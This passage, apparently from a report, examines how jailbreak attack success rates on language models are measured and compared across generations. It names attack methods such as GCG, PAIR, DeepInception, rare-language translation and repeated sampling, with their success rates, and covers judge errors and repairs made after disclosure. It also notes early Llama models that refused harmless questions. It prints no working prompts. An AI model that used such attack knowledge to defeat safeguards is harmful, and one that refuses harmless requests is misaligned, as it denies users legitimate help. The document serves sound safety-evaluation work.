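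Panfilov and colleagues also left four early Llama models out of the 0.83 figure because they were much harder to break than expected from their capability. They suggest that Meta trained these models unusually heavily to refuse harmful requests, and in some cases the models also refused harmless questions. These models are some of the best evidence for the institute's view, since they show safety training outweighing capability. Later Llama models were more capable but followed the general trend.

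The researchers cite Ren and colleagues as finding the same relationship between capability and resistance, but appear to have misread its direction. Ren and colleagues scored the share of attacks that failed, so their negative correlations mean that more capable models resisted jailbreaks slightly less well.

Panfilov and colleagues forecast that human attackers will become less effective as models become more capable than they are. But they hold the attackers' ability fixed in this forecast, and people can use the new models to help them attack.

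### Repairs, and what rests on timing

Developers now also repair many weaknesses soon after someone reports them. Davies's team told OpenAI about attacks on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and Anthropic about attacks on its classifiers, then worked with both companies to fix the weaknesses. A single repair is easy to check, and Anthropic checked its fix after Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards.

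It is much harder to tell whether many such repairs make a model resistant to attacks nobody has reported. Anthropic could have learned something about this from its 2025 public trial, but it deliberately made no repairs that week. Running the trial on two copies of a model, one left unchanged and one repaired as reports came in, would show how much repairs improve resistance.

The UK AI Security Institute credits all three kinds of work for recent progress on biological misuse: training such as deliberative alignment, monitoring such as Constitutional Classifiers, and faster discovery and repair of universal jailbreaks. Its evidence is mostly that the progress followed these changes. Companies made the changes over the same period, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed to the increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours.

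The institute has better evidence that capability isn't the main cause. It took about 30 times as long to break one model on biological misuse as on other harmful requests. The model was equally capable in both tests, so something specific to biology must have made the difference, probably dedicated safeguards. Part of the gap may exist because a company can block dangerous biology without losing many legitimate uses.

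Only classifiers have a large measured effect on an otherwise unchanged model, and that effect was measured on fixed attacks in one subject. The evidence that reasoning over written rules helps comes mainly from comparing different models, and the evidence that repairs make a model more robust in general comes from timing alone. Studies disagree about whether more capable models are easier or harder to attack.

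## When can two attack success rates be compared?

Two attack success rates can be compared when they estimate the same kind of probability and both tests measure it accurately. Published rates often fail to meet one of these conditions. A model's score can change severalfold if the tester allows more tries, chooses different requests or uses a different judge, and any of these can differ between a test of an old model and a test of its successor.

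### The probability behind a rate

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds, just as the survival rate in a drug trial is an estimate for everyone who might take the drug. Three choices define an attack's probability of success. The success criterion determines which replies count as harmful. The distribution of requests determines what the attacker might ask for. The attack conditions cover everything else, including the attacker's access, the number of tries and the model's settings.

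A tester can't observe this probability directly, and has to estimate it using a judge in place of the success criterion and a list of perhaps 100 requests in place of everything an attacker might ask. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore set two conditions for comparing rates. The two underlying probabilities must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each test must measure its own probability accurately (measurement validity). Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one fails the first condition, however many patients take part. Cisco's comparison of single prompts with conversations has a similar flaw, because the requests differed.

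Their main example of a failed comparison involves Generation Exploitation, an attack that leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how a model picks its words. Its developers reported that it succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for GCG, which adds a calculated string of text. But GCG got one reply per request, while Generation Exploitation got 392, eight at each of 49 settings. A scoring model then picked the most harmful-looking reply for the judge. If a request has a 1% chance of working on each try, it has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. The two figures therefore can't show which attack is better. GCG produces 500 versions of its prompt as it runs, so a fairer test would have tried 392 of those.

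Chouldechova and colleagues reran Generation Exploitation with 49 replies at every setting. At nearly all settings, a single reply had about a 20% chance of succeeding, so most of the attack's apparent power came from the extra tries. They also put the 160 questions from Chu and colleagues' study to Llama 2 7B with no jailbreak. Chu and colleagues had reported a 31% success rate when each question was asked once. Asking 50 times, with the model set to vary its wording widely, raised the rate to 83%. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original study scored 88% on that model. The two studies used different judges, so the last two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a complicated jailbreak may work little better than asking the same question repeatedly.

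### Counting the tries

As with repeated sampling, suppose that the tries are independent and that each has the same chance *p* of success. All *K* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*, which leaves:

chance of success within *K* tries = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

A model with *p* = 5% has an attack success rate of 5% if the tester tries each request once. A model with *p* = 1% has an attack success rate of 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%, if the tester tries each request ten times. The second model appears almost twice as easy to break, although any single attempt on it is five times less likely to succeed.

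This formula correctly converts a one-try rate into a many-try rate only if every request is equally difficult. The table shows four sets of requests, each with an average first-try success rate of 1%.

| Chance of success on each try | 1 try | 10 tries | 90 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every request | 1% | 9.6% | 60% |
| 2% for half the requests, zero for the rest | 1% | 9.1% | 42% |
| 10% for one request in ten, zero for the rest | 1% | 6.5% | 10% |
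| 100% for one request in a hundred, zero for the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A one-try test can't distinguish between these cases, but an attacker with 90 tries would get answers to 60% of the requests in the first and only 1% in the last. An update could move a model from one row to another. If a company blocked the few requests that always worked but left a small chance that the model would answer many others, the one-try rate would fall while the rate after 90 tries might rise.

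*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) traces the power law that Hughes and colleagues saw in repeated sampling to this unequal difficulty. Of 159 harmful requests to leading models, a long tail had very small chances of success. Llama 3 8B lacked this tail, and its average success rate didn't follow a power law. This may partly explain why later studies disagree about the shape of the curve.

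A tester who can make only a few tries per request can still estimate how the chance of success varies across requests. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats each request's chance of success as unknown and describes it with a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, *α* and *β*. After *k* successes in *n* tries, the parameters become *α* + *k* and *β* + *n* − *k*. With *α* = 0.1 and *β* = 9.9, for example, the expected chance starts at 1% and falls to 0.5% after ten failures in a row. It never reaches zero, which is sensible because ten failures don't prove that a request is impossible. The starting curve predicts success on about 21% of requests within 90 tries. This prediction is reliable only if the assumed curve is accurate, so running the extra tries is safer when the budget allows.

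The number of tries can also change which of two attacks looks stronger. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small models with published weights, using 50 requests per model. On one of them, Vicuna, Takemoto's rewriting method succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 replies each. DeepInception, a template that sets the request in a fictional scenario, succeeded on 32% with one reply each. When the researchers allowed both attacks five replies per request, DeepInception rose to 66% and the rewriting method fell to 16%. This change also cut the rewriting method's starting points from five to one, which may explain part of its decline.

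### One attack, many versions

Two studies that use the same named attack may have run different versions of it, even if they allowed the same number of tries. PAIR, in which an attacker model searches for a successful prompt by revising its earlier ones, comes with three sets of instructions for the attacker model, and the user chooses the number of rounds of revision. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested nine combinations of these settings on 100 requests to Mistral-7B, a small open model. The best combination succeeded on 69% of the requests, and the average across the nine was 40%. At least one combination succeeded on 88% of the requests. A paper could reasonably report any of these figures as PAIR's success rate.

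The researchers propose publishing all three, along with a measure of how unusual the best result is:

variant sensitivity = (best rate − average rate) / best rate

For PAIR on Mistral-7B this comes to 0.42, where 0 would mean that every version worked equally well. It was 0.80 for an attack that teaches the model a made-up code and then sends the request in that code. Of 36 versions of that attack, the best succeeded on 81% of requests and the average one on 16%, but for every request, at least one version succeeded. The researchers attribute this wider coverage to different versions working on different requests. That is probably mostly right, but each version is also another try, and they didn't check how many more requests the best version would have succeeded on if they had repeated it 36 times.

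These results come from small models, but hosted models can be just as sensitive. The same paper cites an attack that hides requests in computer code. It succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude 2 when the code was in one programming language and 74% when it was in another. Testing an old model with the first language and a new model with the second could triple the measured success rate even if both models had the same defences.

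### Requests that aren't harmful

A comparison of attack success rates can be invalid if the test includes requests that a model may properly answer. Chouldechova and colleagues read the 160 questions from Chu and colleagues' study, which were all meant to break a provider's rules, and found several that seemed innocent. One asked how creators of adult content manage their online presence. Of ten questions about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven might, and answering two would not. Many questions asked whether the model *could* do something forbidden but didn't ask the model to do it. Chu and colleagues had concluded that jailbreaks succeeded most often on political activities despite OpenAI's explicit ban, but Chouldechova and colleagues reject this measurement as invalid.

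Harmless questions also make improvements look smaller. Suppose 30 of 100 test questions are harmless, and an old model and its successor both answer all 30. On the other 70, the success rate falls from 20% to 2%. The overall rate falls from 44% to about 31%, so a tenfold reduction looks like a drop of less than a third. Similarly, in Liu and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both answered every question about political campaigning.

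A tester can expose this problem by asking the same questions without a jailbreak. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested 264 requests both ways on eight models with published weights. The share of harmful replies rose from 11.1% for plain requests to 18.7% for jailbreaks, but three of the larger models gave fewer harmful replies to the jailbreaks. The researchers list several possible reasons, including that a model might recognise the jailbreak and refuse regardless of the request inside it. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 seemed to do this.

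An attack should be compared with plain requests that get the same number of tries. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B, and it gave no harmful answers when they sent each request once. When they sent each one 100 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to half of them, according to their strictest judge. An attack that scored 50% with 100 tries would therefore have added nothing, even though it would look very effective next to a one-try baseline of zero.

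### What counts as a success

Researchers don't agree on what a successful jailbreak is. The MLCommons benchmark team couldn't always reproduce published success rates, partly because studies define success so differently. In some studies, an attack succeeds if the model doesn't explicitly refuse. Others require a real attempt at an answer, or an answer that achieves the harmful purpose of the request.

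An attack's measured success rate can depend more on how success is defined than on the attack itself. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages with little training text, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and judged the replies in three ways. Keyword matching, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave a success rate of 96.0% across the three models. A trained classifier gave 62.7%. A language model following the scoring instructions of StrongREJECT, a jailbreak test that OpenAI has adapted for its own models, gave 2.7%. Of the eight attacks compared, this one had the highest success rate under the first two methods and the lowest under the third.

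The replies explain much of the disagreement. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's final replies and found that 31 had translated the request back into English without answering it. Keyword matching counts such replies as successes because they contain no refusal, but they are useless to an attacker.

StrongREJECT tries to measure how useful a reply would be. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, have a language model decide whether the reply is a refusal and rate how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. The ratings are rescaled so that 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 1, then combined:

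score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, so every refusal scores zero. A reply that engages with the request but says nothing specific or convincing also scores zero. Ratings of 4 and 3 rescale to 0.75 and 0.5, which average to a score of 0.625. Nguyen and colleagues counted any score above 0.5 as a success, so a reply with those ratings would count, but one with two ratings of 3 would not.

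Souly and colleagues compared StrongREJECT with the median of five people's ratings on 1,361 replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching overestimated the harm by 0.48 on average, and StrongREJECT by 0.01. This strongly supports the method as they ran it, but the result may not hold with a different judge model. Nguyen and colleagues used Qwen3-30B, which nobody had checked against human ratings for this task, so the 2.7% could be somewhat wrong. Their targets were also small open models, which may have been too weak to follow requests in rare languages. A stronger hosted model would probably understand more of these requests, and could answer more usefully or refuse more often.

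Two StrongREJECT results aren't necessarily comparable either. A study may report the average score, the share of replies above a threshold, or the share of requests with at least one reply above it. OpenAI's adaptation applies the company's own policies, so it is a different measure.

### Partial answers

Yes-or-no scoring counts a reply that gives away a third of the dangerous information the same as a flat refusal. In *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026) ran 3,312 tests on the hosted models GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and sorted the replies into four levels of severity. By yes-or-no scoring, 22.6% of the attacks succeeded, but the score rose to 52.7% when replies earned partial credit according to their severity.

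The second figure, 52.7%, is an average of credits, so it doesn't mean that more than half of the attacks worked. It depends on how much credit the researchers chose to give partial answers. Even if every attack that succeeded on the first measure earned full credit, the rest must have earned 0.39 on average. An attacker may not find those replies 39% as useful as a full answer, since a third of a recipe may be worthless.

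The choice between yes-or-no scoring and partial credit affects comparisons between generations, because newer models may give partial answers where older ones refused outright. For example, an old model might fully answer 10% of harmful requests and refuse the rest, while its successor partially answers half of them, earning 0.4 credit for each, and refuses the rest. If yes-or-no scoring counts only full answers, the attack success rate falls from 10% to zero, but the average credit doubles from 0.10 to 0.20.

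For most kinds of harm, the MLCommons benchmark separately rates whether a reply treats the harmful act as acceptable and whether it gives practical help. A reply that condemns a crime and then explains how to commit it scores low on the first rating and high on the second. A top rating on either makes the reply a violation. The separate ratings may add useful detail, but they are less reliable than the final verdict. When nine reviewers assessed 40 replies, reliability was 0.88 for the verdict, where 1 is perfect, and 0.54 and 0.63 for the two ratings.

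### When the judge makes mistakes

Even with a clear definition of success, judges make two kinds of error. They miss some harmful replies, and they flag some harmless ones. A judge's sensitivity is the share of harmful replies it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless replies it wrongly flags. The observed success rate is the sum of the harmful replies caught and the harmless ones flagged:

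observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

A judge might detect 90% of successful attacks and wrongly count 3% of failed ones as successes. If an old model's true attack success rate is 10%, the measured rate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.03 × 90% = 11.7%. If its successor's true rate is 1%, the measured rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.03 × 99%, or about 3.9%. The measured rate therefore falls by a factor of only about three when the true rate falls by a factor of ten.

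The problem gets worse as models improve because they give more harmless replies for the judge to misread and fewer harmful ones, so false alarms make up a larger share of apparent successes. In this example, that share is 23% for the old model and 77% for the new one. A model that never gave a harmful reply would still score 3%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) derives the same result for content moderation, where the relative error depends on the false-positive rate divided by the true rate. With a 3% false-positive rate, that ratio is 0.3 when the true rate is 10% and 3 when it is 1%.

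If the judge's error rates are known, a tester can reverse the calculation. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the standard correction, which the statisticians Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

This correction turns 11.7% back into 10% and 3.9% back into 1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends publishing the corrected figure with a confidence interval, because the tester estimates the judge's error rates from a sample of human-labelled replies. That interval can be wide for a robust model. If people labelled 1,000 harmless replies and the judge wrongly flagged 30, its actual false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 4%. The corrected rate for the new model would then range from 2.1% down to slightly below zero.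 A negative rate is impossible, so the lower end means only that the data can't rule out a rate of zero.

### Judges that favour one model

A correction based on one set of error rates also assumes that the judge has the same error rates on both models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true success rate of 50% and the judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly. On the first model, it catches 76% of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The measured rates differ because the judge misses more of the first model's harmful replies and wrongly flags more of the second model's harmless ones.

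Changing the judge can reverse which of two models looks safer. In a study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a judge based on fixed rules found that a jailbreak worked on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, so Sonnet looked safer.

Automated judges disagree about as much in more recent work. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared a classifier built for the task with three general-purpose language models. The classifier caught 97% of the harmful replies, but 16% of the replies it flagged were harmless. The language models caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful replies. At these rates, the classifier would report a success rate about 1.2 times the true one, and the language model that caught the fewest would report about 7% of the true one.

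Gao also found that adding a one-sentence refusal to the start of a harmful reply changed the language models' verdicts in 39% to 88% of cases. This could make newer models look more resistant than they are if they open harmful replies with a refusal more often than older models did. Fable 5.1 sometimes opened harmful replies this way in Franco's sample.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined 6,642 replies that one automated judge had classed as harmful, and which would therefore count towards a success rate. People who labelled these replies considered only 1,437 of them, or 22%, harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies.) Four other judges, tested on equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies from this set, did only slightly better than chance. They would almost certainly do better on a complete set of replies, because the study left out the obvious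 refusals that the first judge had classed correctly. The result is still worrying, because obvious refusals don't inflate a success rate. The judges also sometimes agreed on a wrong answer, so a panel like Franco's reduces the risk of error but doesn't remove it.

In one comparison from that paper, Best-of-N went from the most successful attack to the least successful after the researchers corrected for false alarms. An attack with thousands of tries gives the judge thousands of chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, about 39% of requests will be counted as successful attacks after 50 tries each, even if no reply is harmful. The calculation uses the repeated-tries formula with the judge's error rate in place of *p*, and assumes the errors are independent. Testing a model with 50 tries per request therefore requires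 a far more accurate judge than testing it with one.

### Chance

A model can get a perfect score on a small test even if its true attack success rate is several percent. An attack with a true success rate of *p* fails on all of 50 independent requests with probability (1 − *p*)^50, which drops to 5% when *p* is 5.8%. If all 50 requests fail, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is therefore close to 6%. If the attack succeeded on three of the 50 requests against the older model and none against the newer one, the difference could easily be luck. If the models were equally robust and the attack succeeded three times in total, all three successes would be against the older model about one time in eight.

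The requests must also be different enough to count separately. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a popular set, ask for instructions for making a bomb. A model that refuses one of these will probably refuse most of the others, so refusing all 24 is much weaker evidence than refusing 24 requests on different subjects. Their own set has 313 requests, enough to estimate a success rate to within about 4.6 percentage points with 90% confidence in the worst case. For the difference between two models, the margin is about 6.6 points if the tests are independent. Using the same requests for both models usually narrows it, because the tester can compare the results request by request.

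Collecting only one reply to each request adds another source of chance. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 plain harmful requests to four small open models 20 times each, with five random starting points at each of four temperatures (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests drew a mixture of refusals, partial answers and full answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply gave the same verdict as the full set of replies 92.5% of the time.

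Much of the variation came from borderline requests. On Llama, 89% of the requests about copyrighted material were unstable by Larsen's definition, compared with none of those about self-harm. A test with many copyright requests would therefore vary more from run to run than one about self-harm. Some of the variation also came from the judge, which occasionally gave different verdicts on the same text.

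### Temperature and system prompts

In theory, a model should give the same reply every time when its temperature is set to zero. This setting made Larsen's results steadier, but between 5% and 12% of the requests still got different verdicts. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, note that two hosted snapshots of GPT-4 also varied at a temperature of zero. They took ten replies to each prompt and reported both the average score, which shows how reliably a jailbreak works, and the highest, which shows the worst the model will do. Comparing one model's average with another's highest would repeat the mistake in the GCG comparison on a smaller scale.

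There is no simple way to correct for a difference in temperature. When Chouldechova and colleagues raised the temperature of Llama 2 13B, the success rate for single replies hardly changed except at the highest settings, but the rate for 49 tries rose. Many requests that had never worked gained a small chance of working, while some that had often worked became less reliable. This is a move from the bottom rows towards the top in the table of tries above. In Larsen's test, the models complied least often at the highest temperature, perhaps because their replies were becoming less coherent.

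The system prompt also affects the attack success rate, and an outsider testing an app usually can't control it. A company might release a new model and also add to its app a reminder to behave responsibly, like the one that weakened shared templates in Takemoto's experiment. A tester who used the app for both models would then credit the new model with an improvement that came from the reminder.

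### What a report has to state

Before anyone can compare its success rate with another, a report has to state:

- the model's snapshot or the dates of testing, along with the system prompt, the temperature and the safeguards that were switched on;
- the requests, how the researchers chose them, and how often the model answers them without a jailbreak in the same number of tries;
- the exact version of the attack, including any attacker model, and how many other versions the researchers tried before choosing it;
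- the number of tries per request, the rule for stopping, and whether the rate counts replies or requests;
- the definition of success, the treatment of partial answers and blank replies, and the score a reply needs to count;
- the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate, checked against human labels for each model separately;
- the number of independent requests and the margin of error, with results for each request so that others can recalculate the rate.

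## Why do repeated tests leave the size of the improvement uncertain?

Even a well-run test covers only one version of a model on one date, against the attacks its testers had at the time. Before the next test, the provider may change its filters, developers may train the model on those attacks, and attackers may find better ones. Any of these changes can make an improvement look much larger or smaller than it is, and testing more prompts or using a better judge won't fix this.

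### The model on the day of the test

Researchers often compare a new model's score with an old model's score from months earlier. This assumes the old model would still get the same score, which may be false even if its weights haven't changed.

Anthropic can make its cybersecurity classifiers stricter or looser without retraining the model. The classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless but not clearly safe, which Anthropic calls the "safety margin". It set a larger margin for Fable 5 than for its previous models, so a test of Fable 5 against an earlier Claude model compares the margins as well as the models. Anthropic also expects to block high-risk security work, such as writing exploits, only until it has better ways to restrict access to trusted users. In a later test from an approved account, the model could then help with tasks it used to refuse.

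If researchers refer to a model by an alias, the model behind it may change between tests. A study that used OpenAI's chat-latest alias from early May to the end of August 2026 could have tested four versions under one name.

Testers can measure this kind of drift by testing the old model again. In an invented example, an old model has an attack success rate of 12% in January and 7% in July, and its successor scores 4% in July. The successor's rate is eight points below the January result, but five of those points come from changes to the old product. The full eight points are the better measure of how much safer the company's service became, but only the three-point gap in July shows what the new release added. Even that gap may be misleading if both models sit behind the same classifier, which could hide a larger difference between the models.

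Researchers cannot retest a model after its provider withdraws it, and OpenAI will withdraw four GPT-5 snapshots from its API on December 10, 2026. Researchers can still apply a new judge to saved replies, so a study that publishes only a success rate leaves out data that may be impossible to collect again. The same problem affects studies that use a hosted model as the judge or the attacker, because the provider may retire that model too.

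### Repairs aimed at public attacks

A published attack may fail on a retest only because developers have blocked that particular attack, as probably happened to the templates that users shared for GPT-3.5 in 2023.

Companies also learn about attacks privately. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to testimony by its executive director, Meserole (2026). The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* describes an agreement that these companies signed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks. A jailbreak reported to one company may therefore also stop working on another company's models.

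In *For Research Purpose Only*, He and Li (2026) found that their attack was much weaker on GPT-5.6 Sol after they disclosed it. That model is also newer than the ones they first attacked, so the drop could come from a fix for this attack, a general improvement, or both.

Companies don't repair every weakness that people report. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, says that developers listen to its reports but dispute how severe the jailbreaks are, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. The result of a retest can therefore depend on its date. An attack might still work a week after the report and fail three months later on a model with the same name.

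Gleave also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers that give people a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Their models may do better on published attacks partly because the two companies learn of more of those attacks and can block them. By contrast, a public jailbreak for the predecessor of DeepSeek's V4-Pro still worked on V4-Pro.

Testers can estimate the effect of repairs by keeping some attacks secret. In the invented results below, the public and secret attacks work equally well on the old model.

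| | Public attacks | Private attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | 50% |
| New model | 5% | 40% |

A study that used only the public attacks would report a tenfold drop in the success rate, while one that used only the private attacks would report a drop of one fifth. If the two sets are otherwise similar, about 35 points of the 45-point drop in the public rate come from repairs that didn't carry over to the private attacks. The 5% is a reasonable estimate of the success rate for people who copy jailbreaks from the internet, but a poor one for anyone who can write new attacks.

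Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes safety results for each new model, keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. But it takes its attacks from public competitions, and developers may learn some of the same methods elsewhere. A test on a hosted model also can't stay completely private, because the tester has to send every prompt to the provider. Replacing some of the items in each round would help, as long as the tester also runs the new ones on the old model.

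Public sets of harmful requests have the same weakness as public attacks. A developer could train a model to refuse the exact requests in a popular set, and the model might then refuse them even inside an unfamiliar jailbreak. A tester can check for this by writing new requests on the same subjects and seeing whether attacks succeed more often.

### Yesterday's attacker and today's

Attackers also learn between tests. CyberScoop's September 2026 podcast *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* discusses AI attackers trained with reinforcement learning. It also covers jailbreaks that people found on small models with published weights and that then worked on leading systems. Someone practising on their own copy of a small model can fail thousands of times without the hosted model's provider seeing it, so account bans offer less protection against this method.

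A tester needs to run both attackers on both models to separate changes in the model from changes in the attacker. These success rates are invented.

| | 2025 attacker | 2026 attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 model | 40% | 60% |
| 2026 model | 10% | 60% |

The 2025 attacker succeeds 40% of the time against the older model and 10% against the newer one, so the company could truthfully announce a 75% reduction in the success rate. But the 2026 attacker succeeds 60% of the time against both models, so upgrading gives no protection against it. Someone who tested each model in its own year, using the best attacker available, would have seen the success rate rise from 40% to 60%.

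These results would make sense if the company had blocked the older attacker's methods and done little else. A more general improvement would have lowered the figures in both columns, perhaps to 10% and 20%. The size of the improvement depends on the attacker, so no single percentage can describe it.

A study that changes the model and the attacker together, as Franco's did for Fable 5.1, fills in only two of the four cells. In this example, it would find 40% for the 2025 model with the 2025 attacker and 60% for the 2026 model with the 2026 attacker. How to interpret the rise depends on the missing result for the 2025 model with the 2026 attacker:

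- If it is 90%, the newer model cuts the newer attacker's success rate by a third.
- If it is 60%, the newer model makes no difference to that attacker.
- If it is 45%, the newer model is easier for that attacker to break.

Running all four tests also requires a fairly large set of requests. The 2026 model's advantage is 30 points with one attacker and zero with the other, so the two advantages differ by 30 points. The 95% margin of error on that difference is about 25 points with 50 independent requests per test, and about 12 points with 200.

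The result also depends on how the tester recreates the older attacker. Sending the attacker's saved prompts to the new model isn't enough, as the test of TAP's old prompts on GPT-4o showed. A tester can preserve an automated attacker by using a model with published weights and saving all of its settings. A team of human testers is harder to recreate because it can't forget what it has learned over the past year.

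Repeated tests also require access to the old model. Most studies don't test an old model against a new attacker, and once a provider retires a snapshot, outside researchers can no longer run that test on their own. Researchers who want to use 2027's attacks on a 2025 model will need the provider's help or a model with published weights.

### Why public impressions conflict

Davies said that outsiders find it hard to follow progress on jailbreaks because system cards, academic papers and online posts give conflicting evidence. These sources can all be accurate because they describe different requests and attackers.

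A system card may report strong results in an area where the company has invested heavily, such as biological weapons. Soon after the release, someone may post an offensive reply from the same model on social media. Davies says this happens because some requests are much easier to jailbreak than others. The card's result on biology may still be correct, but it doesn't show that the model resists every other kind of request.

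Online posts also leave out most failed attempts. In Gray Swan's test of jailbreaks that seek help with chemical weapons, an attacker has a 1.4% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra in one attempt and a 5.7% chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon. If 50 people each made one independent attempt with a 1.4% chance of success, there would be about a 51% chance that at least one succeeded. Anyone who succeeded might post a screenshot, while the others would have nothing interesting to share, so readers would see the jailbreak but not the failures.

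Academic researchers often test an attack they have just developed, so they look for models and settings where it works. Security vendors such as Cisco have a commercial reason to find weaknesses. These motives don't make the results wrong, but an average over published studies would give too much weight to new, successful attacks.

A combined score can also rise without any change in resistance to jailbreaks. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public tests with the company's own test of common attack techniques. A model could therefore score higher than its predecessor only because it answers more harmless questions. That may make it a better product, but the attack test's separate score is a better measure of jailbreak resistance.

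### What a successful attack is worth

A model can comply with a harmful request and still give a wrong answer. This is hard to check directly because few researchers can safely test instructions for a weapon. *The Jailbreak Tax*, as summarised on the website Deep Paper, avoids the problem by using harmless questions. The researchers train a model to refuse questions about mathematics or biology, use jailbreaks to make it answer them anyway, and mark the answers. They know how well the original model does on the same questions, so they can attribute a drop in accuracy to the jailbreak.

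The loss can be expressed as a share of the original score:

loss = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

Claude Opus 4's score on harmless questions fell from 74% to 49%, or by about a third, under one of the attacks on Anthropic's classifiers. But these questions are only a substitute for harmful ones, and a jailbreak might damage a long set of instructions more than a short answer.

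Newer models know more, which can outweigh a fall in attacks' success rate. The UK AI Security Institute compares models with scientists on open-ended biology questions about topics such as experiment design and laboratory techniques. The scientists scored 38%. Models scored about 40% below that in 2022 and about 60% above it in 2025, or roughly 23% and 61% of the available marks.

As a hypothetical example, suppose attackers could jailbreak the 2022 model on 20% of requests and the 2025 model on 10%, and jailbroken answers were as accurate as ordinary ones. Attackers would then get correct answers to 20% × 23% = 4.6% of requests from the older model and 10% × 61% = 6.1% from the newer one. The attack success rate would have halved, but attackers would get correct answers about a third more often.

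In a study by the UK AI Security Institute, non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. The study doesn't show that they could have carried out the protocol, which is harder than writing it. But it does suggest that a successful jailbreak can help a novice more than the information already online.

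The number of attempts also matters. In Franco's test, fixed disguises and templates succeeded on Fable 5 0.04% of the time. At that rate, a million attempts would produce 400 successes. If the company halved the rate while attempts grew to ten million, the total would rise to 2,000. These successes might all be minor, or a few might give serious help with a weapon, and it would be impossible to tell which from the count alone.

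### The Frontier Model Forum's severity scale

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. It grades the capabilities the jailbreak gives an attacker, the jailbreak's scope and how easy it is to deploy. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares the scale to CVSS, a standard system for rating software flaws from 0 to 10.

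Anthropic, one of the Forum's members, had already published a more narrowly focused draft scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking. According to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026), its partners on that draft included Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which also belong to the Forum. The two scales may therefore be related, though they aren't necessarily the same. Anthropic's draft scores four things:

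- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different hacking tasks or targets it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

The assessor adds the scores to get a provisional level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor skips the sum and assigns level 0. The assessor can raise the provisional level, for instance if the developer has no quick way to fix the weakness, but can't lower it.

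A scale like this would make some comparisons between generations more informative. If testers found a critical jailbreak on an old model and only low-severity ones on a new model, a record of which models broke would not show the improvement. The scale could also reveal a decline if a newer model had fewer jailbreaks than its predecessor, but more severe ones because it was more capable.

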